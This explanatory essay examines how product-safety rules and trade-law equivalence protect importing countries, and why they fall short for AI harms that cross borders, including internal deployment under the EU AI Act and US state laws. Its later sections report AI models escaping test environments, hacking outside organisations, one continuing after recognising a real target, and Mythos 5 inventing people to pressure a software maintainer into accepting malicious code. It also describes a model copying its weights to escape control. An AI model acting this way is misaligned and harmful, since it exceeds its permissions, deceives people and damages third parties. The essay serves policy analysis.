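# Shared catastrophic AI risk and the limits of product rules that protect importing countries

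## How do product-safety rules and equivalence protect an importing country?

Product-safety rules are laws that set conditions on the goods people may sell in a country. A state writes them to protect its residents and applies them to both imports and domestic goods, which international trade law accepts. Trade law also includes the principle of equivalence, which helps states avoid needless duplication. Under this principle, a state can accept goods that comply with another state's different rules if those rules protect its residents as well as its own rules do. Governments developed this system for goods like food, toys and electrical appliances. Many now also write safety rules for artificial intelligence (AI), and some of the harms they worry about could reach people in countries that never bought the AI system. How much product-safety rules can do about such harms depends on how the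 rules work, which is easiest to see with an ordinary product.

### From the factory to the shelf

A badly made electric kettle can electrocute someone or start a fire when it boils dry. Buyers can't see either danger in the shop because the insulation and cut-out switch are inside the body. If the kettle was made abroad, the factory is beyond the reach of the buyer's courts and inspectors, and the manufacturer can save money by leaving out the switch while others bear the risk of fire. The buyer's government controls entry to its own market, so it acts there.

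Protection begins with a technical regulation, which in trade law means a product rule that sellers must obey. A "standard" is voluntary until a government makes it part of a regulation. The regulation might require that a kettle switch itself off when empty and that its plug fit local sockets. The manufacturer designs the kettle to comply, and then someone has to check it. *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law* (da Fonseca Azevedo, 2024) uses the umbrella term "conformity assessment procedures" for these checks, which include testing, inspection and accreditation. A laboratory boils a few samples dry and measures how much current leaks through the casing. For riskier products, an inspector may also visit the factory to see whether later units will be as good as the samples. Customs officers can stop a shipment that lacks the right papers. Once the kettles are on sale, officials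 can buy some, test them again and order a recall.

Countries have good reasons for wanting different things from the same product. A kettle built for North America's 120 volts would draw more than three times its rated power from a 230-volt European socket. *Standards, Metrology, & Conformity Assessment* (2022), a handbook from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), notes that a country with earthquakes may want stricter rules for building materials, and one with bad air may want lower car emissions. The World Trade Organization (WTO), in an explanation reproduced by the NUS Centre for International Law (2017), attributes the growing number of product rules to richer consumers who want safe, high-quality goods, and to worsening pollution.

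All these rules are a nuisance to exporters, and a government can use safety as a pretext for protecting local producers. But importing countries also need to protect their consumers. In an introduction reprinted by the Jean Monnet Program (2025), the WTO Secretariat asks how a country can make sure that its consumers' food is safe by the standards it considers appropriate. WTO members address both problems in two treaties. The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT) covers product rules for goods in general, such as kettles. The Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures (SPS) covers food safety and the pests and diseases of animals and plants.

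### Harmonization, equivalence and mutual recognition

Trade law has three main ways of reducing the friction between national rules, and people often run them together.

Harmonization means that states adopt the same rule. If every country required the same cut-out switch, the factory could make one kettle for all of them. Under the WTO text on food, members must in general base their measures on international standards where these exist, such as those of the Codex Alimentarius Commission, the international body for food standards. In return, a measure that conforms to the international standard counts as necessary for health, and other members must presume it lawful. A state may still exceed the standard if it has a scientific justification or has chosen a higher level of protection. The TBT Agreement creates a similar incentive, because a regulation that follows the relevant international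 standard is presumed to create no unnecessary obstacle to trade.

Under equivalence, both countries keep their own rules. Suppose the importing country requires a fuse that melts once and permanently disables the kettle, while the exporting country requires a switch that resets itself but must pass a much tougher endurance test. If the two rules prevent fires equally well, the importing country can admit kettles with the resetting switch and still require the fuse in kettles made in its own factories. The importing country makes this decision on its own, and the exporting country does not promise the same treatment in return.

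Mutual recognition does include that promise, because it rests on an agreement between the states. They can agree to recognise each other's rules, so that a kettle that is lawful in one state is lawful in the other. Or they can agree to recognise only each other's tests and certificates, in which case the kettle must still meet the importer's rule, but a laboratory near the factory can certify that it does.

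In practice the categories overlap. Delev and Greaves Siew (2024), in *The Right to Refuse Equivalence of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures*, describe Australia and New Zealand, which recognise each other's food safety standards, and the European Union, whose members recognise each other's product rules across the single market. Both also harmonised many of their rules, and the EU has a common executive and court to make its members comply. Agreements between less closely tied partners tend to be narrower, such as the one the EU and the United States concluded in 2017 on good manufacturing practice for medicines. It seems that states recognise each other's rules most readily when those rules have already become similar.

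### What the two treaties ask of an importer

For products such as kettles, Article 2.7 of the Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT) Agreement requires members to give "positive consideration" to accepting another member's technical regulations as equivalent, even if these differ from their own, provided they are satisfied that those regulations adequately fulfil the objectives of their own. The trade agreement between Britain and India repeats this test almost word for word, as the UK government's *UK-India CETA Chapter 7 Technical Barriers to Trade* shows.

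This is a light duty, since the importer has to consider the request but doesn't have to accept it. The article doesn't specify who must prove equivalence, but the importer has to be satisfied, so in practice an exporter that wants acceptance will have to provide the evidence. The exporter's rules also have to meet the importer's objectives. An exporting country whose kettle rules aim to save electricity can't demand acceptance from a country whose rules aim to prevent fires, however good the electricity rules are.

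Article 4 of the SPS Agreement is firmer. Members "shall accept" another member's measures as equivalent if the exporting member "objectively demonstrates" that those measures achieve the importing member's "appropriate level" of protection. The exporter bears the burden of proof and must give the importer reasonable access for inspection and testing. Members must also consult on equivalence agreements when another member asks, but they need not conclude one.

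The appropriate level of protection, which many governments call the acceptable level of risk, is the level the importing state deems appropriate for protecting life and health within its own territory. Suppose a country tolerates one case of food poisoning per million servings of chicken and requires slaughterhouses to wash carcasses in a particular way to meet that level. An exporter that vaccinates its flocks instead can ask for equivalence, but it must show that its chicken also causes no more than one case per million servings. It can't argue for a looser level, such as one case per hundred thousand.

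An importing country must base its measures on a risk assessment and restrict trade no more than its chosen level of protection requires. It may not set arbitrarily different levels of protection for different situations if this results in discrimination or disguised protectionism. If the scientific evidence is insufficient, it can act provisionally on what it knows, but it must then seek better evidence and review the measure within a reasonable time.

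If the country above declares a target of one case per million but its own slaughterhouses achieve only three, lawyers disagree about which figure an exporter must match. In a dispute over Australian restrictions on salmon, the WTO's Appellate Body distinguished the level of protection a state chooses from the measures it uses to reach that level. On one reading of that ruling, a state could lawfully refuse an exporter that does as well as the state's own producers. Delev and Greaves Siew argue that matching what the importer's own measures achieve should be enough, based on the agreement's purpose, its negotiating history, and the practice of the WTO committee that oversees it. That seems the better view, since otherwise a state could declare a target it never meets and enforce it only against foreigners. On either reading, the exporter must meet the importer's standard.

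States have used the food provision sparingly. Delev and Greaves Siew count only 36 decisions recognising equivalence since 1995 and, separately, 11 notifications of such decisions to the SPS Committee. States may recognise more than they report, or one notification may cover several decisions. Nearly a tenth of the trade concerns that members bring to the committee are about equivalence. Delev and Greaves Siew think the cause is structural, because the agreement in effect gives importers a conditional right to refuse, and importers use it when they don't trust the exporter's regulators. The long dispute over beef from hormone-treated cattle fits this explanation. American regulators judged the meat safe, the EU took a precautionary approach, and the two sides settled only in 2009. Other writers blame complicated procedures, and protectionism surely plays a part.

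For an exporter, 36 decisions in about three decades is disappointingly few, but an importing government may see it differently. Refusing imports raises food prices and strains relations with trading partners, but it lets a government that isn't sure about foreign meat keep it out while it decides.

It is unsettled whether these treaties cover AI. The TBT Agreement applies to goods, and WTO members have not agreed on how their existing agreements apply to digital products. They nevertheless treat the TBT Agreement as relevant to AI. *From Transparency to Standards* (da Fonseca Azevedo, 2025) reports that governments already notify AI rules to the TBT Committee, where other members can comment on drafts and raise concerns. It calls the committee a unique forum for this kind of peer review. According to *Compatibility of emerging AI regulation with GATS and TBT* (2024), the EU's AI Act, which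 prohibits certain AI systems outright, could clash with both the TBT Agreement and the WTO's agreement on services, although WTO law has exceptions under which states may restrict trade.

### Why this works for kettles

The whole arrangement depends on four assumptions, all of which hold for kettles.

- The harm falls where people use the product. A faulty kettle burns down a house in the country that imported it.
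- Refusing the product removes the harm. A kettle that customs officers turn back at the port can't hurt anyone inland.
- Inspectors can find the danger by examining the product or its maker's controls. They can boil a sample dry, or go and look at how the factory tests its switches.
- An error hurts mainly the state that made it. A government that wrongly accepts a lax foreign rule as equivalent exposes its own citizens, so it has good reason to be careful, and its neighbours have little reason to mind.

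The drafting reflects these conditions, although no article of either treaty lists them. Every branch of the SPS Agreement's definition of a sanitary or phytosanitary measure concerns protection "within the territory of the Member" that adopts it. The definition also covers production methods as well as finished goods. Where a measure calls for checks at the place of production, the exporting state must help the inspectors.

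### Frontier models, catastrophe and public goods

An AI model is a computer program that a developer trains by running huge amounts of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well. Frontier models are the general-purpose models that are among the most capable at a given time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can draft a contract, write software or answer a question about chemistry. Most customers never receive a copy of a frontier model. They send requests over the internet to computers that the developer owns or rents, although some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download.

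Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI causes harm on an extreme scale, such as mass deaths or lasting damage to the institutions and infrastructure that people depend on. There is no agreed threshold for how extreme the harm must be. Some scenarios involve misuse, such as someone building a biological weapon with a model's help. In others, the model acts against its developer's intentions and people fail to stop it. Experts disagree widely about how likely these scenarios are. The risk is shared when the harm would fall on many or all countries, regardless of where it began or what they imported.

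An externality is a harm or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. Factory smoke is the textbook case. The owner pays for coal and labour, but the smoke makes people downwind cough. Because the owner doesn't bear that harm, the factory makes more smoke than it would if the owner had to take it into account. A government can tax or forbid smoke from factories in its own country. When the smoke drifts over a border, the people it harms can't vote for a tax on it, because the factory is in another country.

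A public good is something that nobody can be excluded from and that one person can enjoy without leaving less for others. The eradication of smallpox, for example, protects people in every country, including countries that contributed nothing to it. Because countries benefit whether or not they contribute, each is tempted to rely on the others. Protection from a catastrophe that would reach everyone is also a public good. How much protection the world gets depends on whether it is determined by the sum of national efforts, the smallest effort, or the largest.

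## Which AI harms stay within one country, and which reach all of them?

Many AI harms are like the kettle fire in that a government can prevent them by keeping the product out. Four questions help separate these from harms that a government can't stop at its border.

- Where are the victims?
- Would refusing the product have protected them?
- Can the harm spread or be copied?
- Can people reverse it?

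This section classifies harms mainly by whether a country could have avoided them by refusing the product. A harm that occurs in a hundred countries still counts as local if each could have avoided it by keeping the product out. If refusal would have made no difference, the harm crosses borders on its own, and its capacity to spread determines whether it reaches one foreign country or all of them. A government can wait for evidence and make those responsible pay if the damage is reversible, but it has to act beforehand if the damage is not.

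### Five cases

| Harm | Where are the victims? | Would refusal have protected them? | Can it spread? | Can people reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring tool | Where employers use it | Yes | Only through further sales | Largely |
| Faulty medical device | Where patients use it | Yes | Only through further sales | Not deaths, though a recall prevents more |
| Cyberattack from abroad | Wherever computers are vulnerable | No | Sometimes | Usually, at a cost |
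| Pathogen designed with AI help | Possibly everywhere | No | Yes, if contagious | No |
| Loss of control over a model | Anywhere from one company to the whole world | No | Yes, if the model can copy itself | Only while people can still shut it down |

Suppose an employer in France buys a foreign program that ranks job applications and marks down women who took time off to raise children. Every employer that buys the program will make the same mistake, so the harm may be widespread. But France can protect its applicants, whatever other countries do, by barring the program or making the seller test it for bias first. The employer can also reconsider old applications and pay compensation, although this can't undo the years an applicant spent in a worse job.

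An insulin pump that calculates too large a dose can kill, but the harm is local because a country's regulator can protect its own patients by withholding approval. A harm's severity doesn't depend on how many countries it reaches, so a local harm may deserve stricter rules than many that cross borders.

Banning an AI model doesn't protect a country from cyberattacks that use the model from abroad. Criminals in one country can use a model to find a flaw in the software of a hospital in another, even if the hospital's government has banned the model. The ban may make things worse, since the hospital's own security staff can't use the model to find the flaw first. Some attacks also spread beyond their target. In 2017 attackers hid malware, later named NotPetya, in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. The malware reached the Danish shipping company Maersk and disrupted port terminals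 in countries that had never imported the accounting program. Maersk rebuilt its network, at a cost of up to $300 million.

A model could also help someone alter a virus so that it spreads more easily or evades existing vaccines. Travellers would carry the infection even into countries that forbid the model. Closing borders might slow an outbreak and a new vaccine might end it, but neither could undo the deaths it had already caused. A germ that doesn't pass from person to person, such as anthrax, would mostly harm people near the place of release. That place could be in a different country from the model's developer, so the harm can cross a border without reaching every country.

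Loss of control means that people can't stop a misbehaving model. Lesser failures already happen. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Engineers can usually repair the damage from a break-in at one company. In the extreme scenario, a model copies its weights to computers that its developer doesn't control and keeps working there. Shutting it down would require finding every copy, and people in countries that never bought the model would be as exposed as its customers.

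### When one model causes both kinds of harm

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review backed by more than 30 countries and international organisations, sorts risks by their cause. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* summarises its three categories. Malicious use runs from ordinary crime and manipulation to cyberattacks and biological and chemical risks. Malfunctions include unreliable behaviour and possible loss of control. Systemic risks include effects on jobs and on human autonomy.

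Some harms in each category reach much further than others. Malicious use covers a teenager who fakes a nude picture of a classmate as well as a terrorist who designs a virus. The faulty insulin pump and the runaway model both count as malfunctions. Job losses are harder to classify. If American companies replace their call centres in Manila with AI, Filipino workers lose their jobs even if the Philippines bans the software. But those losses are not a catastrophe for every country, and the Philippine government can soften them with benefits and retraining.

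A single model can contribute to both kinds of harm. The seller of the French hiring program may have built it on a frontier model that a criminal elsewhere is using to write malware. France can deal with the bias by regulating the program. It can require the seller to test the rankings and the employer to have a person check the rejections. These rules don't affect the malware, which the model's developer has to address by training the model to refuse such requests, watching for misuse and stopping thieves from copying the weights. The developer largely makes these choices once, for its customers in all countries.

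An importing country can also endanger its neighbours. If a power company lets a faulty model run its part of an interconnected grid, neighbouring countries may lose power too. A government that admits a model without checking its safeguards gives people on its territory a chance to misuse it against people elsewhere. The government has less reason to be careful about such a model than about a household product such as a kettle, because much of the harm from the model would fall abroad.

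### The two tiers of the EU's AI Act

European law already separates an application from the model inside it. The AI Act regulates AI systems (finished applications, such as the hiring program) according to the risks they pose, and general-purpose models according to their capabilities (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025).

A system counts as high-risk because of its use, and there are two routes into this class. The first covers sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The second covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, which Annex I lists. The National Law Review places hiring tools on the first route and medical devices on the second. Providers of high-risk systems have duties similar to those of a kettle manufacturer. They must manage risks, use suitable data, document their work and show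 that the system complies before they sell it.

The rules for general-purpose models start from what the model can do. According to *Article 51* in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, a model belongs to the class "with systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes high-impact capabilities when the developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as a multiplication) to train the model. A computer doing a billion billion of these every second would need almost four months to reach the threshold. Computation is a crude measure of danger, but a developer can estimate it before training begins, when nobody can yet test the model.

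Providers of these models have to evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from attackers. These duties would help with cyberattacks, pathogens and loss of control, but the Act defines systemic risk by its effect on Europe. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines (reproduced in PPC Land, 2025) describe risks specific to the most advanced models that can have a significant impact "on the Union market". So this tier, too, is formally a rule to protect the importing market. Other countries benefit to the extent that developers use the same model and safeguards everywhere. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may also cover some models that companies never release.

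The Safety Report uses "systemic" differently from the Act, to describe broad effects on society from the widespread use of AI. It would class a pathogen designed with AI help as malicious use, but the Act includes the possibility of such a pathogen in systemic risk.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and amended the Act to postpone its main rules for high-risk systems. The rules for Annex III uses such as hiring were due on 2 August 2026 and will now apply from 2 December 2027. Those for AI in regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028. The regulation cites late technical standards and late preparations by national authorities as the reasons for the delay. Europe's standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's briefing. By October 2026 they had published one of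 the standards for high-risk systems.

The Omnibus did not change Article 51. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained enforcement powers a year later. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Developers of frontier models are therefore already under enforceable rules, while sellers of hiring programs have another year to prepare.

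Raposo (2026, *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*) calls the Omnibus more cosmetic than real and thinks that Brussels only gave itself more time. That may be a fair description of the postponements, but two of the other changes matter for separating harms that stay within one country from those that reach all of them.

The first is a kind of equivalence clause. The Commission can limit a requirement of the AI Act for products already covered by an EU law that protects people at least as well. It must specify these cases by 2 August 2027. The clause compares two European laws, so it doesn't benefit foreign regulators, but trade law uses similar reasoning. It applies to AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and there is no similar clause for general-purpose models.

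The other change makes the EU's AI Office, part of the Commission, the sole supervisor of systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, with exceptions for regulated products and several sensitive uses. If a frontier developer sells a hiring tool based on its own model, the AI Office supervises both. If an independent company builds the same tool on the same model, a national authority supervises the tool and the AI Office supervises the model. National authorities still supervise regulated products such as insulin pumps, whoever made the model.

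### Which rules gain from being international?

A harm that crosses borders doesn't necessarily call for an international rule, since governments may find one too slow or expensive to agree on. In *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024) propose four factors that give states a reason to cooperate.

Cross-border externalities are effects of an activity that fall on people in other countries. Regulatory arbitrage occurs when a company moves to a country with looser rules. Uneven governance capacity means some governments lack the experts or money for jobs that others could do for them, such as testing a frontier model. Interoperability is the ability of different countries' rules and tools to work together. For example, a digital label that marks a picture as AI-made is of little use if software in another country can't read it.

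Dennis and colleagues apply the factors to nine policy areas. They find strong benefits from international rules in five: oversight of companies that provide computing power, tracing the origin of content, model evaluations, incident monitoring, and risk management procedures. The benefits are lower or mixed for data privacy, tracing the origin of training data, chip distribution, and reducing bias.

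These findings fit the five cases fairly well. Reducing bias, the remedy for the hiring tool, is in the weaker group. Model evaluations and incident monitoring, which bear on pathogens and loss of control, are in the stronger one. But the nine areas are policies, and a policy may gain from cooperation for reasons unrelated to shared harm. For example, a common label for AI-made pictures would be useful even if every fake picture hurt only people in the country where it was made. Of the four factors, only cross-border externalities bear directly on whether refusal protects anyone.

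The *International AI Safety Report 2026* discusses the same four problems and the drawbacks of solving them through international coordination. Coordination limits national sovereignty, leaves less room to experiment and can take years of negotiation among countries with different values. According to the report, deciding where coordination is needed and in what form is an ongoing challenge. These drawbacks are a reason to keep the list of common rules short.

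### The case for two tracks

If only some harms cross borders, governments could handle local and shared harms differently. For local harms, they would keep their own rules and recognise other countries' rules that give equal protection. For shared harms, developers of frontier models would have the same duties wherever they sell, such as evaluating models for dangerous abilities, securing the weights and reporting incidents.

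On the recognition track, a Brazilian company could have its hiring program tested for bias at home and sell it in France without a second test, if France was satisfied with Brazil's rules. Countries can keep disagreeing about what counts as unfair in hiring, because a government that recognises a weak rule mostly harms job applicants in its own country. Negotiators could focus instead on the common duties, where one country's acceptance of a foreign rule isn't enough because people in third countries are also at risk.

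*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) supports this division with the general argument that externalities can be controlled effectively only if the scope of regulatory coordination matches their reach. "Only" seems too strong, since a large market such as the EU can influence foreign developers by setting conditions for entry. But it has little influence over a developer that doesn't want to sell there.

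The common track barely exists so far. Many initiatives rely on voluntary commitments or broad principles, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). Finland and Norway are leading an initiative for an international body to monitor AI safety; 20 other countries have signed the initiative and the EU supports it (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). Monitoring would be a start, but it is weaker than a duty on developers, and the United States opposes international regulation of AI.

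Nobody can split a model in two, but governments would only have to divide the rules that apply to it. A refrigerator, for example, has to meet national rules on wiring, which protect the household, and treaty limits on gases that damage the ozone layer, which protect everyone. Separating the rules is harder for a model. An engineer can change a refrigerator's gas without touching the wiring, but the knowledge of chemistry that helps a student may also help a poisoner. The national and common rules can also conflict. A country might protect privacy by forbidding developers to keep records of users' conversations, while a common duty required them to look for signs of weapons research in those conversations. Governments would need to agree on a rule for such conflicts, and negotiating it would be hard.

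The other objection is that governments and companies will fight over the classification. A government with a promising AI company has a motive to call a danger local, while a rival government has a motive to call it shared. *Position* (2026) warns that one country may rate a system low-risk and another rate the same system high-risk. It proposes a common technical format for describing AI risks, alongside national laws. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) calls for an internationally recognised system of risk categories and cites the International Atomic Energy Agency's scale for nuclear events. But that scale rates events after they happen, and governments would have to classify a model beforehand, when there is much more to argue about.

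In the EU, for example, a developer can contest the presumption of systemic risk by showing that its model lacks the dangerous capabilities, as Technology's Legal Edge explained in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The threshold that triggers this presumption dates from 2023, and Article 51 requires the Commission to amend it when technical progress makes this necessary. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update despite requests from experts and EU governments.

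Disputes of this kind are a nuisance, but they don't defeat the proposal, since food regulators also argue about risk and still have to decide what to let in. The type of mistake regulators make matters more. Wrongly treating a dangerous model as a local matter leaves people in other countries unprotected, and they can't correct the mistake by refusing to buy it, while wrongly treating a harmless model as a shared danger means some unnecessary testing for its developer. That favours a low threshold for treating a model as a shared danger, with the burden on developers to argue for an exemption. But a low threshold also gives regulators more models to examine, and the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers took effect.

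## Can an AI model cause harm abroad before anyone sells it?

Unlike a kettle, a frontier model can do damage in another country before anyone sells it there. Developers train and test models on computers that may be able to reach the internet, and their own staff use the models before customers do. In 2026, models being tested at two American developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, broke into the computers of outside organisations. OpenAI never meant to sell the model mainly responsible for its break-in, so importing countries had no product to refuse.

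### From training to release

Training produces a file of weights, and anyone who steals a copy can run the model if they have powerful enough computers. They can also remove its safeguards, and the developer can't monitor their use or cut off their access. A stolen model is therefore more dangerous to other countries than the same model on sale. The theft can happen as soon as the weights are worth stealing, which may be months before release.

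A model can also cause an accident during training. Developers used to train language models mostly on text, but they now also have models attempt tasks on a computer and reward them for succeeding. A model in training can therefore act on other machines if the barriers around it fail. Those barriers failed at OpenAI in May and June 2026, when models in training reached the internet despite the company's restrictions, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

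When developers test a model, they often switch off safeguards to learn what it could do at its worst. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack computer systems when the models got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test answers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its own AI models broke out of testing* (2026) identified one of them as GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available. Another, which OpenAI later found was mainly responsible, was a prototype that the company said was "never intended for public release" (OpenAI, 2026). Hugging Face is based in New York, but the models could just as well have broken into a company in Lisbon, and a Portuguese ban on OpenAI's products would not have protected it.

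The news prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which models got into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. A different model caused each incident. Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising that it was attacking a real company. An internal research model stopped when it reached the same conclusion, but it had already scanned about 9,000 targets and broken into one. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions.

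The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had a similar accident in July. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten of the runs, models took 19 actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer, who approves changes, into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made the task seem impossible to complete legitimately.

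The AISI case is limited evidence about harm before sale, because GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the market. Mythos 5 probably was too, at least for some customers, since Anthropic had published its system card (the safety report that accompanies a new model) by the end of July. But nobody could buy either model in the form that AISI tested, so a rule about the version on sale would not have covered the version that attacked the project. The test also involved only a British institute and American developers, so if the maintainer lived in a third country, that country's government had no say in it.

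Better instructions may not be enough to prevent such accidents. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models showed similar results.

Internal deployment begins when a developer's own staff start using the model for their work. It can last for months, or permanently if the company never releases the model. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it (Pistillo, 2026, *Internal deployment in the AI Act*). *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains why this stage can be riskier than a release. Staff often use versions that comply with any request, and a company may let the model read its private code, change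 experimental programs and start training runs, which customers can't let it do. A model that was going to escape its developer's control would have a better chance with this access than through a customer's chat window.

Developers also use models to build their successors. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining how much this speeds up research at Anthropic. It estimated that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the acceleration (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The 80% figure is tentative, and the estimate of the overall speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the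 key evidence from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Although faster research doesn't hurt anyone abroad by itself, it leaves foreign governments less time to prepare. They were already slow, as the EU showed when it postponed its high-risk rules. Faster research may also widen the gap between the models a company uses and the ones it sells. Regulators who examine only the products would then know less about what the company's best models can do.

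Release can also be gradual. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, which is unusually good at finding flaws in software, to selected organisations but not to the general public. The restriction made misuse less likely but kept the model from defenders outside the group. If someone had stolen the model, computers would have been exposed even in countries that had no organisations in the group and so had imported nothing.

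Foreign governments can ask to test a model before its release, but they may have to rely on the developer to agree. Anthropic bypassed the UK AI Security Institute for the first time by releasing Mythos 5.1 without submitting it, according to Jones (2026) in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*.

### How far back does the EU's AI Act reach?

The AI Act grew out of European product-safety law, so most of its duties depend on a provider putting something on the market or into use. Those duties don't clearly apply to a model that a company keeps for itself. The Act doesn't expressly mention internal deployment, and whether it covers it is still an open question. Most of the arguments that Pistillo examines are based on Article 2, which sets the Act's scope.

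Article 2(1)(a) covers providers that place AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, or put AI systems into service in the EU, wherever they are based. "Putting into service" includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union". Suppose an American developer gives an unreleased coding assistant to its engineers in Dublin. On Pistillo's reading, the developer has put a system into service, so the Act applies. If only its engineers in San Francisco use the assistant, this argument fails.

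The duties that deal with catastrophic risk apply to general-purpose models, but only systems can be "put into service" under the Act. A developer therefore has these duties only if it has placed its model on the market. The Act defines this as first supplying the model for distribution or use on the EU market "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. Pistillo notes that the EU's deforestation law counts use in a trader's own business as commercial activity, and argues that the AI Act could do the same. Describing a company as marketing a model to itself is odd, but the Commission's 2025 guidelines give the argument some support, since their examples of placing a model on the market include certain internal uses.

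Two other provisions could apply to internal systems. Article 2(1)(b) covers deployers, meaning organisations that use an AI system in their work, if they are established or located in the EU. Article 2(1)(c) covers providers and deployers elsewhere if people use the system's output in the EU. Article 2(1)(c) might therefore cover a system in San Francisco that writes code for a European service, although a court would have to decide how direct the connection to the EU must be.

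Under Recital 97, a provider that builds its own model into a system and puts the system into service has also placed the model on the market. The recital exempts a model used in purely internal processes, provided that these aren't essential to supplying a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law, which help courts interpret the articles but don't create duties by themselves.

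A developer could argue that a model that helps to write its next commercial model is not essential to supplying that new model, because its engineers could manage without the help, only more slowly. That argument gets less convincing as AI does more of the work, so METR's findings at Anthropic strengthen the case for coverage.

The main arguments against coverage rest on two exclusions. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. A company might claim this exemption for any model it uses for AI research. Pistillo would limit it to models specifically developed and deployed for that purpose alone, so a model that also drafted contracts for the legal department would not qualify. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or a system enters service. Pistillo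 reads this exclusion as covering the work before internal deployment, but not internal deployment itself.

That seems a sensible way to reconcile the provisions, but it would probably not cover the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI was testing a research prototype that it had no plan to sell. Article 2(8) does not exclude tests in real-world conditions from the Act, but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, and OpenAI had planned a sealed test. The Act might not have applied to the prototype even if the victim had been European. Laws against hacking generally require intent, and nobody at OpenAI intended the break-in.

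If the developer sells the model in Europe, the Act also covers much of what happened before the sale. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the computing threshold for systemic risk, which can happen before training ends. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks throughout the model's life, including during development. The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. Signatories must report how they have used the model to develop or evaluate other models. But a model that never leaves the company may never be sold in Europe, so these duties may not apply to it.

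The enforcement powers the Commission gained in August 2026 would be hard to use against such a model. Ordering the model's withdrawal from the European market would have no effect if it had never been on that market. A fine or a demand for information could still have some effect, but the Commission would first have to find out that the model existed and persuade a court that the Act covered it.

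### Duties that begin with the developer

California and New York, by contrast, have passed laws that cover AI models before they are sold. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), signed in September 2025, applies to companies that have trained a frontier model or started to train one, whether or not they sell it. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if developing, storing, using or deploying a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must assess and manage the catastrophic risk from using their models internally. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, signed in December 2025, also covers internal use. Kwon and Casper compared the two laws as they stood in January 2026.

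| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on internal use | Every quarter | Every quarter |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Must developers register? | No | Yes |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No |
| Independent checks on what developers report | No | No |

These laws avoid most of the European argument about what counts as a market. A developer in San Francisco has duties under SB 53 even if it has no customers anywhere. But these laws mainly require disclosure. A company largely writes its own safety framework, and its reports on internal use are confidential summaries for state officials. Foreign governments, such as Kenya's or Spain's, have no right to see those reports, though their citizens face the same risk.

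Kwon and Casper also examined the AI Act and a proposed US federal law, and found three gaps in the oversight of internal deployment. The first is uncertain scope. The European dispute over Article 2 is one example, and the state laws have a milder version of the problem because they don't define important terms such as "extensively". The federal proposal is the weakest on scope, because regulators could enforce it only after a company released a model to outsiders.

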